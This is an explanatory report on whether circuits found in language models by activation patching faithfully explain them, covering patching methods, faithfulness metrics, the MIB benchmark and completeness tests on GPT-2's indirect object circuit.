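# Are circuits found by activation patching faithful explanations, and what do robustness guarantees add?

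## What a circuit is and how activation patching finds one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the source of one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The usual way to find and test one is activation patching, in which researchers overwrite some of the network's internal values while it runs and measure how the output changes. A circuit can do well in such tests because it is how the network actually reaches its answer, or only because it can reproduce that answer under the conditions of the test. Some recent work proves mathematically that a circuit keeps agreeing with its network under small changes, but it is not obvious how far such a proof helps to tell the two cases apart.

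### Networks as graphs of components

A network's computation forms a directed graph, in which each node computes something and each edge carries the result to a later node. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this choice as a separate step before any patching. A "component" is any unit at the chosen level, including a connection. In an image classifier, the components may be single neurons, or filters that detect a small pattern anywhere in the picture. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, they are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position.

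Heads and MLP blocks communicate through a running sum called the residual stream. Each one reads from the sum and adds its output to it, so each has an edge to every later one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

G is the whole graph, a circuit C is a subset of G, and the complement is everything in G that is not in C. A circuit cannot run alone because its components take input from the complement, so the experimenter has to supply values for the missing parts. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), C(x | a) is the output of the circuit on input x when the complement holds the values a, and G(x) is the output of the full model. Two researchers who agree on C but choose different values for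 a are testing different functions.

### The indirect object circuit

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and a simple rule for finding it is to output the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time.

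Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. Previous token heads and induction heads together supply the same signal by a second route. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely, and backup name mover heads take over the copying only when the regular ones are disabled.

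All of these are attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running normally in their main experiments, counting them in neither the circuit nor its complement, although disabling every MLP block after the first destroys the model's ability to do the task. "The circuit for indirect object identification" therefore means the circuit among attention heads, with the model's other components intact.

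### Three runs and two directions

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. For the running example, the clean prompt can be the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which makes "John" the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

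1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the experimenter stores the value of every component of interest.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but one component receives its stored clean value. Everything after it recomputes as usual.

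Most researchers score the result with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is one answer's logit minus another's, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" 15 and "John" 11, a difference of 4, and the corrupted run gives 11 and 13, a difference of −2. Patching one head's clean value into the corrupted run yields 12.5 and 11.5, a difference of 1. The patch recovers 3 of the 6 units between the two runs, so the head's normalised score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The score can fall outside that range because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a patch can overshoot the clean behaviour or push the model the opposite way.

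The experiment also runs in reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version above denoising: it restores part of a corrupted run and tests whether the restored component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Suppose noising the same head lowers the clean difference only from 4 to 3, a sixth of the distance. This is consistent with the denoising result, since the head can supply half of the effect when it alone is restored even if the model loses little without it, perhaps because other heads carry the same information.

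Logic gates illustrate the asymmetry. If the output requires both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong, but damaging A alone in a clean run breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A succeeds and damaging A has no effect. An experimenter who patches single components in only one direction will miss one of these structures. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that denoising can mislead because a late component's clean value already includes the effects of every earlier component that fed it. Restoring a name mover head may restore "Mary" without any patch to the duplicate token heads, so this result doesn't show whether the duplicate token heads matter.

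Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" reveals heads that track which name repeats. It doesn't reveal heads that register only that a name should come next, because that is true of both prompts. Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, to learn which heads pass information to which. Path patching replaces a head's value only along chosen routes to chosen targets. They first found three heads whose direct route to the output mattered most (the name movers), then looked for the heads that fed those three, and continued backwards through the network.

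### What to put in place of a value

The replacement value can also come from sources other than a clean or corrupted version of the prompt. Zero patching sets a component's output to zero, mean patching sets it to an average over a dataset, and resample patching uses the value recorded on another input. If a component outputs 6 on the current prompt, 5 on average and 4 on another prompt, zero patching removes all 6 units, including a constant 5 that later components may rely on as a fixed offset. Mean patching removes only the 1 unit particular to this prompt. Resample patching replaces the 6 with 4, a value the network actually produces, but one that carries information about the other prompt.

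Wang and colleagues found that patching with zeros gave noisy results, so they used mean activations instead. The dataset used to compute the mean also matters. Every prompt in their task repeats a name, and an average over those prompts would have preserved the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect, so they averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Conmy and colleagues preferred resampling, arguing that zeros and means can both push a model into states it would never normally reach. A circuit's score can change considerably with the patching method.

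Testing a whole circuit means patching its entire complement at once, and this is where the second sense of logit difference comes in: the gap between the circuit's score and the model's score for the same answer. Hadad and colleagues require a gap of this kind to stay below a set tolerance. The two senses can give opposite verdicts. Take the clean run above, with "Mary" at 15 and "John" at 11, and allow a tolerance of 1:

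| Output of the circuit | Gap between the two answers (model: 4) | Gap between circuit and model on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" 12, "John" 8 | 4, a perfect match | 3, a failure |
| "Mary" 14.5, "John" 14 | 0.5, most of the preference lost | 0.5, a pass |

The failure in the first row may be harmless. If all the other logits also fell by 3, the circuit would assign each word the same probability as the model does. The pass in the second row is more worrying, because the circuit barely distinguishes the two names. Checking both logits would reveal this problem.

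### Automated search

Because the graph has tens of thousands of edges, researchers automate the search. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge it substitutes the value from a corrupted run and uses KL divergence to measure how far the reduced graph's output probabilities are from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge and continues with the smaller graph. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The search is greedy, because it never reconsiders a deletion, and it needs a separate run for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sending component's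 output, z′ − z, by the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give scores for all edges. The estimate is inaccurate when the loss is flat at the clean input but changes closer to the corrupted one, so Hanna and colleagues average the slope over several blends of the two inputs, five in practice. They call this version EAP-IG, after the older technique of integrated gradients. The researcher builds a circuit from the edges with the largest scores but still has to run it with everything else patched, because each score is an approximation and concerns one edge at a time.

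### Four claims about a circuit

If the search returns a small circuit that performs well, researchers might draw any of four conclusions about it, each a stronger claim about the network than the last.

The weakest claim is that the circuit matches the model on sampled inputs, meaning that C(x | a) is close to G(x) on the prompts in a test set, either for each prompt or on average. Wang and colleagues showed a match on average. The full model's mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and their circuit came within 0.46 of it, which they describe as 87% of the model's performance.

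A stronger claim is that the circuit matches the model on every input in a region, including inputs nobody tested. Consider a network that takes a number x and outputs x + 10·max(0, x − 0.5), and a circuit that keeps only the first term, with the second patched to zero. The two agree exactly at the samples 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.6 the model outputs 1.6 and the circuit outputs 0.6. No finite set of samples can rule out such a gap, so the claim needs a proof that covers every point in the region.

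One can also claim that the circuit matches the model under interventions, which change values inside the network. Agreement on every possible input does not ensure this. Wang and colleagues discuss a model with two identical subcircuits that answers "yes" if either of them does. A circuit made of one subcircuit, with the other patched to "no", agrees with the model on every input. If we disable the circuit's subcircuit in both, the model's answers stay the same but the circuit fails. If we instead patch the other subcircuit with a "yes" recorded on a different input, the circuit answers "yes" to everything. Conversely, agreement under many interventions on a handful of prompts does not establish agreement on the rest of the input region.

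The strongest claim about a circuit is that it is the mechanism the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a mechanism as the organisation of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a behaviour. To describe a mechanism, a circuit has to contain the components that produce the behaviour, in the roles they actually play. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, assumes this when it defines a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses", but its criterion of faithfulness is whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit only as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they warn that several different subgraphs may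 do so. Their definition is safer because it does not assume that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses, which has to be argued for separately.

Supporting a circuit claim takes more than one kind of experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* requires evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which finds candidate circuits with EAP-IG, also compares them with random edges and repeats the discovery on different samples. Claims about what each component does need separate evidence. Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Unlike the 87%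 figure, this result supports the label "name mover".

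## Faithfulness as matching the model's output

Most published tests of circuits check only the weakest of the four claims, output faithfulness. A circuit has this property if patching everything outside it leaves the model's output nearly unchanged on a specified set of inputs. Researchers measure "nearly unchanged" in three main ways, which can give conflicting results for the same circuit.

### Three measures of a match

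Let d_G(x) be the model's logit difference between the right and the wrong answer on prompt x, and d_C(x) the circuit's. The share of the logit difference recovered, which Wang and colleagues used, is

mean of d_C(x) / mean of d_G(x) × 100%

A negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong answer on average, and a score above 100% means that it prefers the right one more strongly than the model does. Many researchers also subtract a baseline d_∅, the mean difference that remains when every component is patched:

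(mean d_C − d_∅) / (mean d_G − d_∅)

If the mean difference is 4 for the model, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the fully patched network, the plain share is 3/4, or 75%, and the normalised share is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. The normalised share excludes the preference that exists without the circuit.

Both of these use only two logits, whereas KL divergence compares the full probability distributions over the next word. For one prompt, it is the sum over all words w of p_G(w) · ln(p_G(w) / p_C(w)), where p_G and p_C are the probabilities from the model and the circuit. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it becomes large when a word has a high probability under the model but a very low one under the circuit.

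The third measure is agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer. Some papers instead measure accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer is correct. Correcting the model's mistakes raises a circuit's accuracy but lowers its agreement with the model.

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of four prompts, and only two words are possible:

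| Prompt | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered | KL divergence | Same choice as the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 175% | 0.04 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 150% | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 100% | 0 | yes |
| 4 | −1 | −25% | 1.21 | no |
| Average | 4 | 100% | 0.32 | 75% |

The average share is perfect, although the circuit matches the model on only one prompt and reverses the model's answer on another. Overshooting on the first two prompts cancels the failure on the last. KL divergences can't cancel this way because they are never negative, but an average of 0.32 could come from a circuit that is slightly wrong on every prompt or badly wrong on a few. Here prompt 4 alone contributes 95% of the total.

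### Six choices behind one score

The first systematic account of how far these scores depend on the experimenter came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They describe an evaluation by six choices, to which the measure itself adds a seventh:

- the level of detail, such as attention heads, single neurons or finer features
- what the experimenter patches: a whole node, a single edge, or an entire path from input to output
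- the replacement value: zero, a mean, a value from another input, or random noise
- whether to patch at every token position or only at specific ones
- the direction: putting corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run
- whether to patch the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier studies of circuits and related model components, and no two had made the same six choices. Some differences that look harmless matter. For example, one common test of whether a circuit is enough for a task is to run the clean prompt and patch the circuit's complement with corrupted values. Another is to run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean values. The second test is less strict because clean information can leave the circuit's components and reach the output through edges outside the circuit.

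Miller and colleagues then re-tested the indirect object circuit. Its original score of 87% came from patching whole heads with mean values and taking token positions into account. Patching edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower with resampled values than with means, and lower when every token position was patched than when only specific positions were. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the test closest to their hypothesis patches edges at those positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 did.

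Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and it was higher for prompts that name the subject first. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gave substantially higher scores on their circuit too.

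Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the patching method. The docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. When Miller and colleagues patched edges, it did much better with means than with resampling. Its discoverers had resampled whole nodes, and they might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled edges. The sports players circuit, from the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Patching everything in the model with means reduces its accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling everything gives 0%, because the replacement values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Its discoverers wanted to find where the model retrieves the fact and did not propose a complete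 circuit, so this result does not refute them.

Results in newer work still depend on the patching value. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026) tested the same 26 heads for indirect objects and obtained a normalised score of 0.956 when patching with means and 0.644 when patching with resampled activations.

### Whole nodes, single edges and constant signals

Automated searches such as ACDC return a list of edges, but researchers often evaluate the result by nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how this affects the score. In what they call source-level evaluation, any node with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all its outgoing edges. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean values. If a search selects 3 of a head's 200 outgoing edges, an edge-level test patches the other 197, while a source-level test patches none.

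In their copying task, the model reads a series of unrelated words, then sees the opening words again and has to predict the word that followed them the first time. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC on five kinds of input and then tested the core of edges common to all five resulting circuits. Depending on the model, this core answered 12% to 62% of prompts correctly at edge level and 51% to 99% at source level. The gap between the two levels was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

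These figures are for the common core, which lacks many of the edges in the individual circuits. At edge level, each full circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, so the result does not imply that published circuits are 85 points worse than they appear. It does show that a set of edges can score almost perfectly on a source-level test when it can hardly do the task, so such a test is a poor way to check claims about particular edges.

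Edge-level scores were lower here, whereas Miller and colleagues found them higher for indirect objects. The two comparisons used different tasks and measures, and a finer test can raise or lower the score. Cutting an edge that was helping the wrong answer can increase the logit difference. For instance, GPT-2's negative name mover heads reduce the right name's logit, so a patch that weakens them could give the circuit a larger logit difference than the full model.

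Accuracy depended on the patching value in this study too. The copying circuits were found using resampling, and under resampling their average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across the five models. Under mean patching it ranged from 14% to 68%, and under zero patching the largest models fell close to chance.

An experiment on single neurons suggests one reason for such differences. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question, he selected 12 MLP neurons by the size of their effect when set to zero. He then measured the answer margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's. Because he patched the selected neurons rather than the rest, the experiment tests whether the model needs them, not whether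 they can reproduce its output, but both kinds of test require choosing a replacement value.

Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and zeroing a group chosen on the first ten questions cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. By the usual standards this would be good evidence that the neurons help the model pick the right capital.

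Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those recorded on other capital questions, and separately with the mean over other questions. Each replacement changed the margin by about 0%. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their own average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model relies on this almost constant signal, so removing it does damage, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about Paris or any other capital. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this because it tests whether the group matters, not what information it carries.

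The same thing can happen when neurons like these lie outside a circuit. The circuit may fail under zero patching even if it contains everything specific to the task, but it passes under resampling.

### Failures behind a good average

Even with all the choices fixed, a circuit can match the model on average and fail on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Outliers that large are to be expected when the model barely prefers either name, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The wide spread in the middle is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have both a good mean and a low variance across prompts, because otherwise its high and low scores may be cancelling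 out.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched directly for the inputs where a circuit's output differs most from the model's. They tested published circuits for three tasks involving indirect objects, docstrings, and "greater-than" (giving a later year for the end of a war). For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs on all million pairs.

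| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst prompts for the indirect object circuit often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic ones. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so others might also cause failures. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the docstring circuit used the same corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not mention it. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. These cases had a simple explanation, since they paired a late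 year such as 94, which leaves few possible answers, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any.

This test was harder than the one the circuits' discoverers used. In the original indirect object data, the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in their names. Here they could also differ in the object and the place, so the patched complement carried that unrelated information too. Some of the divergence may therefore come from how the prompts were paired rather than from a missing part of the name-finding mechanism. Still, every prompt came from the ordinary template for the task, and a researcher who relied on the average would not have known that having a necklace as the object affects how closely the circuit matches the model.

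Random sampling can bound how common such failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent inputs, the 99.5th percentile of the sampled divergences is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, and a correspondingly smaller margin between the two percentiles, takes 31,236 inputs. This method does not bound the divergence on the few inputs beyond the chosen percentile.

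An average can also easily hide how a circuit behaves on inputs the model gets wrong. In one test set that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that corrected every one of those mistakes but matched the model everywhere else would still agree with it on 99.1% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model answers correctly and incorrectly. With mean patching, the indirect-object circuits they tested matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The original 26-head circuit, with its score of 0.956, reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

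Several of these circuits reproduce the model's errors less well than its correct answers, even though the searches that found them minimised KL divergence from the model's own output, right or wrong. The gap in those circuits therefore can't be explained by a search objective that rewards only correct answers. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. When Gemma 2 answered hard multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of the examples used for discovery were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors.

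A better alternative explanation is that errors tend to be low-confidence answers, which any small disturbance can flip. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers of equal confidence. For Llama 3.1 on the same science questions, matching for confidence lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so low confidence accounts for the whole gap in that case. For indirect objects, a gap remained in every configuration.

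Zhang and colleagues raised the 26-head circuit's agreement with GPT-2's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% by adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of the same size did worse, as did shifting the output towards the wrong name. This is good evidence that the original circuit leaves out components that help to determine GPT-2's answer on some prompts, even though its average score barely reflects the omission.

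### The MIB benchmark

With so many choices open, two papers that report 90% faithfulness may not be comparable. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes most of the choices so that researchers can compare discovery methods. Its circuit part covers indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and science questions, and uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the values for patching, and the final scores come from a private test set.

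A discovery method has to provide a series of circuits and not just one. MIB tests circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% of the network's edges, and computes the normalised share of the logit difference, f, for each. It then summarises the curve of f against size in two ways:

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

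If f is 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If f is 3 at every size, the circuits favour the right answer three times as strongly as the model does, so CPR rises to 3 and CMD to 2. Only CMD measures output faithfulness as defined here. Mueller and colleagues defined CPR for finding the components that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance.

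In their first results, EAP-IG was the best method on average. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama to 0.22 on the hard science questions, compared with about 0.7 for random edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a shared task the same year. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another repeated the scoring on different samples of the data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign.

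The first team's combined method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for indirect objects in GPT-2. No single series of circuits could have both values, because CMD can never be smaller than CPR minus 1. The two numbers describe different circuits because researchers using the official evaluator choose the edges with the highest positive scores for CPR and those with the largest scores of either sign for CMD (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026). A method that does well on both therefore produces a useful ranking of edges, but not necessarily a circuit that is both strong and faithful. The same paper adds a second-order correction to the usual gradient estimate and improves on EAP and EAP-IG by both measures in five of six settings.

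The method that Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) present in *Matryoshka attribution* currently leads the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a single ranking of components by training on circuits of many sizes at once. They trained it to maximise the logit difference, so a high CPR is expected. They also point out two flaws in CPR. First, it has no upper limit, so an extreme overshoot at one size can hide failures at others. Second, it measures area on a linear scale, so half of the score comes from circuits with more than 50% of the components. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25 there, because f has to reach 1 when the circuit is the whole network.

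Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared this method with their own on the public test set, using circuits made of whole nodes. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, but mostly because their output overshot the model's. The paper's own method did better on CMD, with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over twelve combinations of model and task, against 1.0 for Matryoshka. That is an average CMD of about 0.24 against 0.92. A method can therefore lead the benchmark on CPR with circuits that match the model's output poorly.

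*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components with a negative effect. These components have large scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower f. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may include the negative components before the positive ones that balance them. It is weaker against CMD's aim of matching the model's output, since a circuit without GPT-2's negative name movers would describe GPT-2 less accurately.

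CPR and CMD give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a grammar task where one ranking of components recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while another recovers nothing until it includes about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second ranking does slightly better on both CPR and CMD. The first does better, by 0.76 to 0.59, on a score that gives equal weight to each step on a logarithmic scale of circuit size.

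### What stating the method settles

One could reply that the scores do not conflict, because researchers who patch in different ways are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues take this view themselves, writing that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all should patch with zeros. One who wants to know only how the model picks the right name should patch with means over similar sentences. Mueller and colleagues likewise hold that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task.

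Miller and colleagues' best case is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiled program, so anyone can check how it works. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position, which is the same for all inputs of the same length. Zero patching destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit it. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that patch by resampling, but compared their results with the correct circuit for zero patching, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for resampling instead, and had all three methods work on edges, the methods recovered it perfectly.

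The reply also accounts well for Yavuz's neurons. Qwen3-0.6B's answer depends on their constant signal but not on how they vary between questions. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful once its author states the patching method, the inputs and the measure, and there is no reason to expect one score to suit every purpose.

But not every disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. A researcher who reports a set of edges but tests whole nodes has tested a different, larger circuit than the one reported. The order of averaging and dividing doesn't correspond to any interesting difference between tasks either. And a full description of the method does not make the circuit a good match when the test that best fits a hypothesis gives a median well over 100%, as it did for indirect objects.

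Stating the method also does not show whether the circuit would pass other tests. Search methods select circuits that do well under one kind of patching, and Mueller and colleagues found, as they expected, that circuits did best when discovery and evaluation used the same kind. A high score therefore partly measures how well the search fitted the test. The copying circuits that lost much of their accuracy under mean patching may be an example, although mean patching could also have caused the loss by damaging the rest of the network.

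A deeper difficulty is that the correct circuit for an ordinary trained model is unknown. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. MIB includes one model that Mueller and colleagues trained to identify indirect objects through a known circuit. They scored methods on it by the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one, where guessing gives about 0.5. Patching each edge individually, with no approximation, had the lowest CMD of any baseline for indirect objects in GPT-2, at 0.02. On the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44. They suggest that the method may have done poorly because it needed so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests edges one at a time. These results show that a method's success at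 matching outputs in one model is weak evidence that it can find the right components in another. They don't show that the GPT-2 circuits contain the wrong edges, since the edges were checked only in the other model.

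## Faithfulness as matching the model's causal mechanism

A circuit can match a model's outputs without computing them the way the model does. Suppose a network computes "a and b", stores the result in a component m, and then outputs "m and d". An explanation that combines a, b and d in a single step gives the right output on all eight inputs. It goes wrong only when someone intervenes inside the network. With a off and b and d on, the network and the explanation both output "no". If an experimenter then switches m on, the network outputs "yes", but the explanation has no m, so it still predicts "no".

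*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of error in a toy model whose true computation is known. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute network that researchers use to trace circuits in more readable units. In the toy model, the transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the chain.

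Mechanistic faithfulness rules this out because it requires the circuit to be the mechanism the model uses. Testing for it requires intervening on the circuit's components as well as on the rest of the model.

### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it still produces the behaviour when the experimenter patches its complement. Tests of output faithfulness measure sufficiency. A circuit is necessary if patching it and leaving its complement intact destroys the behaviour. It is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the behaviour.

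A hypothetical network outputs "yes" when component D is on and at least one of components A and B is on. The input turns all three on, and patching a component turns it off.

| Circuit | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no |
| A, D | yes | yes | no |
| A, B, D | yes | yes | yes |

The circuit of A and D is sufficient and necessary, but it leaves out B. Removing the circuit breaks the behaviour only because the circuit includes D, so the necessity test does not reveal B.

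Some papers use "completeness" for what this report calls necessity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a completeness score of 0, meaning that none of the behaviour remains after the circuit is patched. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a similar score for 16 circuits of 20 neurons each. Fourteen of them reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word, but patching the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some words, a small circuit was enough to make the prediction, but the rest of the network could largely make it too.

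Wang and colleagues proposed a test that can detect a missing B. Let F be the mean logit difference between the two names, and K any subset of the circuit C. The experimenter patches K in both the circuit and the full model G, and compares the results:

|F(C \ K) − F(G \ K)|

The circuit is complete if this incompleteness score is small for every K. In the example, patching A leaves the circuit with only D, so it outputs "no", while the network still has B and D and outputs "yes".

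The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads such as the name movers, and subsets built by a greedy search that added one node at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and the groups had small scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of them had in common.

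They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its mean logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so a researcher judging by output alone would have preferred the simpler circuit. Patching random subsets or whole groups showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the two did about equally badly under the greedy search.

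Niels and Iván, in a LessWrong post on these criteria, object that the test only removes components, though one would expect a test for missing parts to add them and see whether the circuit improves. They also note that when K is empty, the incompleteness score is the gap between the circuit's output and the model's, so a circuit can count as incomplete because it contains too much. In their example, node A does the task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. The circuit of A and the +1 node fails the test, and deleting the +1 node makes it "complete".

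These objections are good reasons not to read a high score as a count of missing components. But a high score still shows that the circuit and the model respond differently to the same damage, and a mechanistically faithful circuit should respond as the model does. Niels and Iván's remaining point, that a circuit has to include every backup component to pass the test, is harder to settle. They think one can argue for or against that requirement.

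### Backup components and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues patched all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over the copying. The backup name movers are the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the patch. Before the patch, four of them behaved much like name movers, and the other four attended to the names in different ways. A researcher who judged the name movers by the effect of removing them would have concluded that they hardly matter.

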